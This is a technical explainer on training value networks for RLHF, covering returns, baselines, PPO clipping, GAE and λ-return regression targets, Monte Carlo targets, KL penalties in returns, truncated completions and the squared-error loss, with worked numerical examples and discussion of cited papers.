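# Training a value network for RLHF by regression on the returns of sampled completions

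## What a value network predicts and where it sits in the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using scores for the text it writes. The model answers a batch of prompts, a scorer rates the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the original method, the scorer is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between alternative answers. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker often replaces the reward model and either compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests.

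Many RLHF training runs also include a value network, which many papers call the critic. It takes an unfinished answer as input and predicts the score of the finished answer. Developers train it by regression on the scores of answers that the language model has produced. The optimiser uses the difference between each answer's actual and predicted scores to update the language model.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

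A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The text it generates in response to a prompt $x$ is a completion, with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. At token $t$, the model's input is the prefix $h_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far. The model assigns a probability $\pi(y_t\mid h_t)$ to each possible next token, and the sampler draws one. The language model is the policy because it serves as the rule for choosing the next token. The draw is the only source of chance, since the new prefix is the old one with the drawn token appended. The completion ends when the policy produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

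The outcome reward $R(x,y)$ arrives once, at the last token, from the reward model or the checker. RLHF usually adds a KL penalty, a charge for drifting from the model that training started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ from the score, partly to keep the policy's text in the range where the reward model is valid. The probability of a completion is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. The reward at token $t$ becomes

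$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}+\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one summary logged in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the end-of-text token receives a reward-model score of 4.50 and every other token receives a KL penalty. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on automatically checked answers often omits this penalty. Without it, every reward except the last is zero.

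Three quantities follow from these rewards. The return is the sum of rewards from a given token to the end, the value is the return to expect from a prefix when the current policy writes the rest, and the advantage is how much better a particular token turns out than that expectation:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k,\qquad V^{\pi}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t\mid h_t],$$

$$A^{\pi}(h_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t\mid h_t,y_t]-V^{\pi}(h_t)=r_t+V^{\pi}(h_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(h_t),$$

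with the value after the last token set to zero. Reinforcement learning in other fields usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1. Language-model work almost always leaves the factor at 1, as did both Ziegler's team and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Lambert's reason is that the score judges the completion as a whole, so discounting would shrink the credit of early tokens on no principle.

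If a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no KL penalty, the value of a prefix is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. The value at the prompt is then 0.5. If the first token commits the policy to a wrong formula, and it recovers from this mistake one time in ten, the value drops to 0.1 and that token has an advantage of −0.4.

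The value of a prefix is the mean of its return distribution, and a sampled completion gives only one draw from that distribution. Squared-error regression can estimate the value from such draws because the prediction that minimises expected squared error is the mean. A network $V_\phi$ that minimises $(V_\phi(h_t)-G_t)^2$ over enough sampled prefixes therefore approaches $V^{\pi}$, even though any single target may be far from it.

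### Why subtracting a prediction helps

The policy gradient, the direction in which to move the policy's weights $\theta$, is an average over sampled completions:

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(G_t-b(h_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ gives the direction in weight space that makes the sampled token more likely, and the factor in front sets the size and sign of the update. With the baseline $b(h_t)$ set to zero, the formula is correct on average but noisy.

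A baseline can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, as an example with two completions shows. Suppose a policy with a single weight chooses between completion A, with reward 1, and completion B, with reward 0, each with probability one half. With the usual logistic parametrisation, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and sampling B gives 0 × (−0.5) = 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the policy isn't updated when B is sampled. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantages are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the estimates are 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the mean is unchanged and the variance is zero.

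Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which completion is better. Without a baseline, the estimates become 5.5 and −5, which still average 0.25 but lie much farther from it. A baseline of 10.5 brings both back to 0.25. This matters in RLHF because a reward model fitted to comparisons learns differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shifted their reward model before training the policy so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

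The mean stays put for any baseline that depends only on the prefix. Averaged over the possible next tokens, the baseline's contribution is

$$b(h_t)\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)=b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid h_t)=b(h_t)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The argument fails if $b$ depends on the token that the policy is about to draw or on anything that follows from it. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, state the permission more broadly: a baseline may also use outside information, such as a reference solution, provided that it is independent of the next token once the prefix is known.

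Choosing $b=V^{\pi}$ makes the factor in front an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. If a badly trained value network is used only as a baseline, it makes the gradient noisier but leaves its average correct. If the network's predictions also replace rewards not yet counted, which is called bootstrapping, its errors can make that average wrong.

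The average reward for the prompt can also serve as a baseline and needs no network, but it is the same for every token in the completion. Suppose the policy above has written most of a correct proof, and the value network's estimate has risen from 0.5 to 0.95. If the completion then receives a reward of 1, the prompt-level baseline gives the closing tokens an advantage of 0.5, the same as the tokens that introduced the key idea. The value network gives the closing tokens an advantage of only 0.05, because the proof was already likely to succeed.

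### One iteration of PPO

RLHF practitioners usually train value networks as part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for updating the policy. PPO repeats a short cycle, each time on fresh completions.

1. The policy generates completions for a batch of prompts, and the training program stores the probability of each sampled token. Ouyang and colleagues used 512 completions per iteration and 256,000 over the run, which makes about 500 iterations.
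2. The reward model or checker scores each finished completion. A frozen copy of the starting model processes the same tokens to supply the KL penalty, and the program assembles the rewards $r_t$.
3. The value network processes each completion and outputs a prediction $V_\phi(h_t)$ at every token position.
4. From rewards and predictions the program computes an advantage and a regression target for every token. In the simplest version the target is $G_t$ and the advantage is $G_t-V_\phi(h_t)$; generalized advantage estimation (GAE) has a parameter λ that lets later predictions replace part of the observed reward. Both numbers then stay constant for the rest of the iteration.
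5. The optimiser updates the policy with the advantages and the value network with the targets. Ouyang and colleagues split the 512 completions into eight minibatches and went through them once, while Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch.

Step 4 computes the advantages using the value network from before it was fitted to the current batch. Schulman and colleagues explain this order in the 2015 paper with an extreme case. If the network were first fitted so closely to the batch that every one-step difference $r_t+V_\phi(h_{t+1})-V_\phi(h_t)$ became zero, the advantages built from those differences would also be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

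Step 5 raises a difficulty of its own. After the first gradient step the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples, and repeated steps on old samples can carry it far off. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit the movement with a clipped objective, which the optimiser maximises:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(A_t\,\rho_t,\ A_t\,\bar\rho_t\big)\Big],\qquad\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid h_t)}.$$

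Here $A_t$ is the estimated advantage from step 4 and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_t$ is $\rho_t$ limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. The ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage increases the objective until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, after which the gradient is zero. For a token with negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective until the token is 0.8 times as likely as before. Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so if other updates have moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the full gradient still applies to correct it. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the 2017 paper reports an average of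 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

The clip limits how far the objective encourages each token's probability to move, but it doesn't check the direction, which depends on the sign of $A_t$. If a completion earns a return of 0.5 from a prefix whose true value is 0.4, the update should raise the token's probability slightly. A value network that predicts 0.7 makes the advantage negative, so the update lowers the probability instead. Such baseline errors average out over many samples, by the argument above, but not within one batch, and a policy trains on a limited number of batches.

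### How it differs from the reward model

The two networks are easy to confuse, since both are usually language models whose output layer returns a single number instead of word probabilities. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, list four models in a standard PPO run:

| Model | Input | Output | Weights during training |
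|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prefix | Probabilities of the next token | Change |
| Starting model | The same prefixes | Probabilities for the KL penalty | Fixed |
| Reward model | Finished completion | One score | Fixed |
| Value network | Every prefix | Expected return from that prefix | Change |

The reward model answers a question about a text, and the answer does not depend on who wrote it. The value network answers a question about a text and a policy together. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time early in training and 70% later, the correct value of the bare prompt rises from 0.2 to 0.7, while the verdict on any particular solution stays as it was. The value network must therefore keep training for as long as the policy does. (Reward models can change too: Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during runs in which they went on collecting human judgements. They did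 so because the policy's text had moved away from the text on which the reward model had learned.)

Scoring unfinished text does not make a reward model a value network. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* shows one reward model's output at every token of a completion, and most of the values before the end-of-text token are negative, whatever the final score. The model was trained only on comparisons of finished answers, so it never learned to predict the final score from a partial answer. A value network learns to predict through regression on returns, and the paper describes the trained network as in effect a per-token reward model. Its prediction also includes the KL penalties on the remaining tokens, which the reward model's score leaves out.

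### From PPO to group averages and back

The early RLHF papers adopted value networks along with PPO. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to summarise, using one network as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues, summarising Reddit posts with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, used a separate value network, initialised from the reward model. They separated the networks so that value updates would not damage the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, separate networks earned clearly higher reward but needed more memory. Ouyang and colleagues kept this design for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions. They paired policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with the same 6-billion-parameter value network. A 175-billion-parameter reward model had trained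 less stably, which made it a poor starting point for the value network, and a value network of that size would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

The memory that a value network requires also motivated an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several completions of each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adopted GRPO, noting that the value network is typically as large as the policy, and DeepSeek-R1 then applied it to reasoning at larger scale. Lambert also cites the lack of established best practices for learning a value function from a language model. Besta and colleagues report that by 2026 reasoning systems were often trained without a value network.

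Group-mean methods treat the whole completion as one action with one reward, so every token receives the same advantage. Training also has to wait for the slowest completion in each group, which becomes a bigger problem as reasoning traces get longer. These two weaknesses revived research on value networks in 2025 and 2026. VAPO, a PPO-based system from 2025, used a value network to train reasoning models. In 2026, Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI compared group means with value networks on a 4-billion-parameter model. An ordinary value network beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. A value network that also received information hidden from the policy, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku, reached the highest training reward in all four experiments, each run with two or three random seeds.

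## Forming the regression targets from sampled completions

The training program assigns a regression target to every prefix in a batch. A completion of $T$ tokens has $T$ prefixes, from the prompt alone to the prompt plus all but the last token. The program already has the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$ and the predictions $V_{\text{old}}(h_1),\dots,V_{\text{old}}(h_T)$ that the value network made before the update, and it computes the targets from these. Methods differ in how much they rely on the predictions.

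### Using only observed rewards

The simplest target is the return itself, which the program sums from the last token backwards:

$$G_T=r_T,\qquad G_t=r_t+G_{t+1}.$$

This is a Monte Carlo target because it contains observed rewards and no predictions. It needs no sampling beyond the completion and is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value.

With an outcome reward, no KL penalty and no discounting, $G_t=R(x,y)$ for all $t$. Every prefix of a wrong solution gets the target 0, and every prefix of a correct solution gets 1, even if it contains a mistake that the solution later corrects. To predict 0.7 for a prefix with a 70% success rate, the network has to average ones and zeros. Most prefixes that extend more than a few tokens past the prompt occur only once in the data, so the network has to average over different prefixes that it represents in similar ways.

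A batch of 1,024 completions with 5,000 tokens each contains about five million targets but only 1,024 independent outcomes, so the number of targets overstates the amount of evidence.

### Replacing later rewards with predictions

In the most extreme form of bootstrapping, the target consists of one reward and the next prediction:

$$\hat V_t^{(1)}=r_t+V_{\text{old}}(h_{t+1}).$$

This one-step target excludes the randomness of everything after token $t$. From a prefix with even odds of success, the Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, while the one-step target might be 0.47 or 0.52 depending on the token drawn. However, the one-step target is correct on average only if the predictions at the next prefixes are.

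Between the extremes, a program can count $k$ rewards before it switches to a prediction. The λ-return averages these $k$-step targets over all $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

$$\hat V_t^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}r_{t+l}+V_{\text{old}}(h_{t+k})\Big)+\lambda^{T-t}G_t.$$

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) gives these weights for completions of finite length. The full Monte Carlo return gets the weight not assigned to the shorter estimates, so the weights sum to 1.

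Programs rarely evaluate that sum directly. They first compute advantages by GAE, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 for simulated robots. GAE starts from the one-step surprise $\delta_t$, which is positive if the outlook after token $t$ is better than the network had predicted before it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{\text{old}}(h_{t+1})-V_{\text{old}}(h_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\hat A_{t+1}=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l}.$$

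The prediction and the advantage after the last token are both zero. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and $\hat A_t=G_t-V_{\text{old}}(h_t)$. At any λ, adding the old prediction back turns the advantage into the λ-return:

$$\hat V_t^{\lambda}=\hat A_t+V_{\text{old}}(h_t).$$

Many implementations form their targets by this addition, as Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) note in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. The λ chosen for the advantages then also applies to the targets, unless the code separates the two.

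If the checker awards 1 to a four-token completion whose per-token KL penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, the reward at the last token is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

| Token | Reward | Old prediction | δ | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.95 | Target, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.883 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.6 | −0.22 | 0.95 | 0.908 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.956 | 0.69 |
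| 4 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For λ = 0.95 the program works upwards from the last row. The advantage of token 4 is 0.28. Token 3 gets 0.29 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.556, token 2 gets −0.22 + 0.95 × 0.556 ≈ 0.308, and token 1 gets 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.308 ≈ 0.383. Adding each token's old prediction to its advantage gives the targets in the table.

At the second token, the choice of target determines whether training raises or lowers the prediction. The network predicted 0.6 before this token and 0.4 after it, but the completion then succeeded. Training on the one-step target of 0.38 would lower the 0.6 prediction, while training on the Monte Carlo target of 0.95 would raise it. Either target could be better, since the success may have been luck from a poor position or the 0.4 may have been an error.

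During the update, the program holds the targets constant even though they include the network's own output. This is a semi-gradient method, since it differentiates the error only through the prediction, and it can be unstable. At λ = 1 the issue disappears because the targets no longer include the network's output.

### How much of the final reward reaches an early prefix

In the λ-return, the weight on the final reward is $\lambda^{T-t}$. With λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 at the first of the four tokens above, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 a hundred tokens before the end. With λ = 0.99, it is 0.37 a hundred tokens before the end, but only 0.00004 at a thousand.

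According to Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, the default of λ = 0.95 came to language models from robot simulators and video games. It did limited damage in early RLHF because completions were short. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* used 0.95 on summaries of at most 53 tokens, so the final reward kept about 7% of the weight even in the value target for the prompt alone. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so with the same λ the final reward has almost no weight in the targets for early tokens.

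Yuan and colleagues describe the effect as a reward signal that decays to essentially zero on its way to the early tokens. The final reward's weight in the target does shrink this way, but the target itself does not, because the remaining weight falls on the network's own predictions. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 at every prefix of a completion that ends with a reward of 1 and carries no KL penalty. With λ = 0.95, the target a hundred tokens from the end is 0.994 × 0.5 + 0.006 × 1 ≈ 0.503, so regression on it leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

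If the policy stayed fixed, the error would eventually disappear. The real reward dominates the targets of late prefixes, so predictions there improve, and in the next round those better predictions enter the targets of earlier prefixes. With a network that can represent any function, repeated regression leads to the true values at any λ. But each round carries the correction back by only about 1/(1 − λ) tokens, which is 20 for λ = 0.95. Carrying it through a completion of 5,000 tokens would take about 250 rounds, half as many as in the whole InstructGPT run, unless the network generalises well from late prefixes to early ones. The policy also changes in every round, so the true values change before the correction reaches the early prefixes.

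Bootstrapping persists because it removes a great deal of noise. If the predictions are exact, the surprises along a completion are uncorrelated, and the variance of the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_t]=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{2l}\,\mathrm{Var}[\delta_{t+l}].$$

If a prefix has even odds of success and a thousand tokens to go, and each of those tokens contributes equally to the uncertainty, the standard deviation of the advantage estimate is 0.5 at λ = 1 and about 0.05 at λ = 0.95. With an exact value network, lowering λ loses little, because each token's effect appears immediately in that token's δ. Schulman and colleagues add that λ < 1 introduces bias only where the value function is inaccurate, whereas a discount factor below 1 introduces bias regardless.

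Noise in the value network's regression targets averages out as data accumulates, but the network learns any bias in them. The policy update is more sensitive to noise because it multiplies each sampled token's gradient by that token's own advantage. Yuan and colleagues interpret their results this way, though they present this difference between the networks as a direction for research, not an established finding.

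In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues report that they tried λ-return targets in place of Monte Carlo ones and noticed no difference in performance. λ did matter for the policy's advantages, and the best results on a walking biped came from values between 0.96 and 0.99. Their robots received a reward at every timestep, so a target that covered only the next 25 steps still included many observed rewards. A language model's completion typically has no reward until the last token, apart from KL penalties. This probably explains why λ-return targets were harmless for the robots but harmful for language models.

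### Separate values of λ for the policy and the targets

If the policy needs low noise and the value network needs low bias, each can have its own λ. Yuan and colleagues call this decoupled GAE. The program runs the backward recursion twice over the same rewards and predictions, once with λ = 1 for the targets and once with a smaller λ for the advantages. The second pass takes only a few extra additions per token. Their full method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), also pretrains the value network before policy training begins. In 2026, Wei and colleagues described λ = 1 as the typical setting for targets in decoupled GAE.

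The VC-PPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mostly on competition mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They used λ = 1 for the targets and varied λ for the policy. The scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt on the AIME (an American mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Codeforces programming problems.

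| λ for the policy | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Every λ setting below 1 beat λ = 1 on all three tests. The difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to mean much, and the paper recommends any value from 0.95 up to, but not including, 1. Some bootstrapping in the advantages evidently helps when the value network is trained on Monte Carlo targets.

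The paper's theoretical justification is weaker. It argues that any value function, however trained, can be used in the policy's GAE formula without biasing the policy gradient. The proof rewrites the advantage as a weighted average of $k$-step returns minus $V(h_t)$, then drops $V(h_t)$, which is valid because it depends only on the prefix. But the $k$-step returns also contain the predictions $V(h_{t+1}),V(h_{t+2}),\dots$, whose prefixes include the token whose probability the update will change, so errors in these predictions do not average out. The claim holds at λ = 1, where these predictions cancel, but does not hold in general for λ < 1.

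A small example shows how badly it can fail. Take the single-weight policy from the baseline example, which picks A or B with equal probability, but now let A and B be opening tokens, each followed by a fixed sequence of tokens. Completions that open with A earn 1 and those that open with B earn 0, so the true gradient is 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25. Suppose the value network wrongly predicts 0.2 at every later prefix after A and 0.6 at every later prefix after B. With λ = 0, the gradient estimate averages 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.1, so training makes B more likely. With λ = 0.95 and a hundred tokens still to come, the average is −0.098, and larger batches reduce the noise around that average without correcting it.

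The claim is true in the narrower sense that using a different λ for the targets does not itself add bias. The bias comes from errors in the value function, whichever targets produced them, and Monte Carlo targets at least estimate the right quantity.

VC-PPO's component ablation probably doesn't show whether the Monte Carlo targets produced its gains. Removing decoupled GAE lowers the AIME score from 41.9 to 29.4, and that run also scores 66.7 on AIME with 32 attempts per problem, 46.9 on GPQA and 9.9 on Codeforces. The run with λ = 1 for the policy scored 29.4, 66.7, 46.9 and 8.4 on the same four measures. Three of the four scores match to the decimal, and the likeliest explanation is that both rows describe a run with λ = 1 throughout. If so, the run "without decoupling" kept its Monte Carlo targets, and the loss of 12.5 points came from noisier advantages.

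No two runs in these tables clearly differ only in the target's λ. Ordinary PPO, with a λ of 0.95 for both advantages and targets, scored 5.6, but it also lacked the pretraining. *VAPO* (2025), which builds on the same ideas, reports that removing decoupled GAE lowered the 2024 AIME score by 27 points, from about 60 with the full method. It attributes the drop to exponentially decaying reward signals, which makes sense only if the targets returned to a λ below 1. This result is therefore better evidence on targets than the VC-PPO ablation, though still indirect.

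### Changing the target and nothing else

Qi and colleagues ran the comparison that the VC-PPO tables lack. They made the task deliberately easy by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should bring the reward on such a set close to 100%, so a failure points to the optimisation rather than a lack of ability or reward signal. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations, and each iteration made one pass over 1,024 completions in four minibatches. The team also tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 answers per problem, to check performance on problems outside the training set.

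They changed one component at a time and kept each change that worked. Standard PPO collapsed after an initial rise, even at λ = 1. Replacing its clipping rule with one that limits the change in a token's absolute probability made training stable at λ = 1, but lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again. They then used 0.99 as a stress test, because it lets the value network's errors into the policy update. Confining the network's predictions to the range of possible rewards helped. They then kept λ at 0.99 for the policy and compared value targets computed with λ = 0.99 and λ = 1. The λ = 1 targets, which are the Monte Carlo returns, gave steadier training reward, faster convergence and a steadier AIME score.

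In the bootstrapped run, explained variance (the share of the targets' variance that the predictions account for) rose quickly to nearly 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The network was largely fitting a smoothed copy of its own earlier output, so the high value was misleading, though it normally indicates a good fit.

Suppose a network predicts 0.9 for solutions that begin by restating the problem and 0.1 for all others, although the opening doesn't affect success. With λ = 0.99, the real outcome has a weight of 0.00004 in the target a thousand tokens before the end. The rest of the target comes from the network's own predictions, so the targets are also about 0.9 and 0.1. The network matches them almost perfectly, but its explained variance measured against the rewards that the completions earned would be negative.

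The experiment used one small model and a training set chosen for overfitting, and the comparison already included the new clipping rule and the confined predictions. But it does isolate the effect of the target, and even λ = 0.99, which bootstraps much less than the usual 0.95, did harm. For long completions with an outcome reward, Monte Carlo targets are the sensible default.

### Averaging several continuations

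Monte Carlo targets are noisy because each one uses the return of a single completion. Averaging the returns of $K$ continuations sampled from the same prefix reduces this noise without bootstrapping. This is easier with a language model than in most other environments, because restoring an earlier state only requires feeding the prefix back in.

For a reward of 0 or 1 and a true success rate $p$, the average has a standard error of

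$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

At $p=0.5$ that is 0.5 for one continuation, 0.17 for nine and 0.03 for 256. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) dropped the value network and used the average return of nine continuations as the value in PPO. They tested this on school and competition mathematics with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. On the smaller model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations, $K$, went from 1 to 3 to 9. They also used averages over 256 continuations as the ground truth for evaluating value networks. A developer could instead use such averages as regression targets, which would be as unbiased as single returns and less noisy.

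The obstacle to sampling several continuations from each prefix is the number of tokens to generate. If the program samples eight continuations from each of 20 evenly spaced prefixes of a 1,000-token completion, the continuations average about 500 tokens. That adds 20 × 8 × 500 = 80,000 tokens, 80 times the length of the original completion. Sampling from all 1,000 prefixes would add four million.

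The measured overhead was lower in *VinePPO*, which computed one advantage per reasoning step instead of one per token, used fast generation software and had no value network to train. Iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller. Because each update was more accurate, training still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and about one third for the smaller. The solutions in those experiments were far shorter than current reasoning traces, so the method may well be slower relative to PPO today.

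If the aim is to train a network, the 80,000 tokens could instead generate 80 new completions of the same length, each supplying a Monte Carlo target for all of its 1,000 prefixes. New completions bring in new prompts and more varied text, while continuations make the targets more precise at a few chosen prefixes. New completions therefore seem better for routine training. Continuations are more useful when a precise value at a particular prefix matters, as in checking a network's accuracy.

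The average return of sampled continuations is an unbiased value estimate only for the process that generated them. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of credit assignment, notes that feeding text back into the model may not reproduce the exact internal state it had when it first wrote that text. The survey recommends measuring how much repeated estimates from the same prefix differ. Changing the sampling settings is a larger risk, because continuations sampled at another temperature, or with a length limit that restarts at every prefix, estimate the values of a different policy.

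Sometimes researchers deliberately sample completions from a policy other than the one whose value they want to estimate. In *ProAct*, which studies agents that play games such as 2048 and Sokoban, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model needed three to six seconds for each move. Sampling many continuations from the model itself was too slow, so they used a policy that moves at random to play the games out. The resulting estimates are quick to compute and have low variance, but they measure how well random play would do from a position. They would be biased as regression targets for the language model's own value, and playing more random games would not remove the bias.

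### KL penalties inside the return

The 2019 reward formula, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still uses, subtracts a KL penalty at every token. The Monte Carlo target at a prefix is then the score minus the penalties on the tokens still to come. In the four-token example, the λ = 1 targets therefore rise from 0.94 to 0.98 as fewer penalties remain, although the outcome is the same.

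The penalties still to come can be a large part of what the network has to predict. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, β was 0.05, and in two runs with 1-billion-parameter models the policy drifted until the log-ratios summed to about 50 and 85 per summary. The expected return at the prompt was therefore about 2.5 points below the expected score in the first run and 4.25 points below it in the second. This difference is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the starting model are identical, so the correct values change during training even where the scores stay the same.

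Lambert notes that some programs put the KL penalty in the policy's loss instead. This is standard in GRPO. When the penalty is in the loss, the value network's targets should leave it out, since including it would penalize the policy twice. Padding can also cause errors. Programs add dummy tokens to shorter completions in a batch, and a penalty computed on those tokens would change the returns of the real ones. Lambert's example code prevents this by multiplying the running sum by zero at every padded position.

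### Completions cut off by the length limit

Some completions reach the length limit before the policy produces the end-of-text token. They have no natural final reward, so the program must assign one before computing their targets. Lambert warns that a reward model's scores for truncated text are unpredictable, and advises scoring only completions that end properly and penalizing the rest. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* assigns −1 to any completion without an end-of-text token.

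Such a constant penalizes unfinished completions only if it is lower than the rewards for finished ones. In one example from the same paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary by the supervised model, which is less than a summary that never ended would have received.

The rule for handling truncated completions affects what the value network learns to predict. Suppose the policy exceeds the length limit on 20% of its attempts at a problem and answers correctly on 60% of the others. If truncated completions score 0, the value of the prompt is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they score −1, it is 0.28. Discarding truncated completions produces targets that average 0.6, which overstates the value of every prefix that might reach the limit, especially long, rambling ones.

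The program can also treat the length limit as an interruption and use the network's prediction at the cutoff in place of the missing reward. This suits cases where the policy could have kept writing and the limit exists only to save computation. However, it reintroduces bootstrapping into targets that are otherwise Monte Carlo, at prefixes longer than any with an observed reward. If the limit also applies when the model is in use, an unfinished answer is a failure, and a fixed low score is the correct reward.

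## Fitting the network: the squared-error loss and its settings

Once every prefix has a target, fitting the value network is ordinary supervised regression with unusually noisy labels. A short proof shows that the squared-error loss still trains the network toward the value.

### The mean minimises the loss

Fix a prefix $h$ with true value $V=\mathbb{E}[G\mid h]$, and let the network predict $v$. Writing $v-G$ as $(v-V)+(V-G)$ and expanding the square gives

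$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-G)^2\mid h\big]=(v-V)^2+2(v-V)\,\mathbb{E}[V-G\mid h]+\mathbb{E}\big[(V-G)^2\mid h\big]=(v-V)^2+\mathrm{Var}[G\mid h].$$

The middle term is zero because the returns average to $V$. The variance does not depend on $v$, so the loss is smallest at $v=V$. Averaging over all the prefixes that the policy visits splits the loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(h)-G)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(h)-V^\pi(h))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[G\mid h]\big]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}.$$

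No network can remove the noise, because it comes from tokens that the policy has not yet sampled. The proof works for any target whose average at each prefix equals the value, but bootstrapped targets are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

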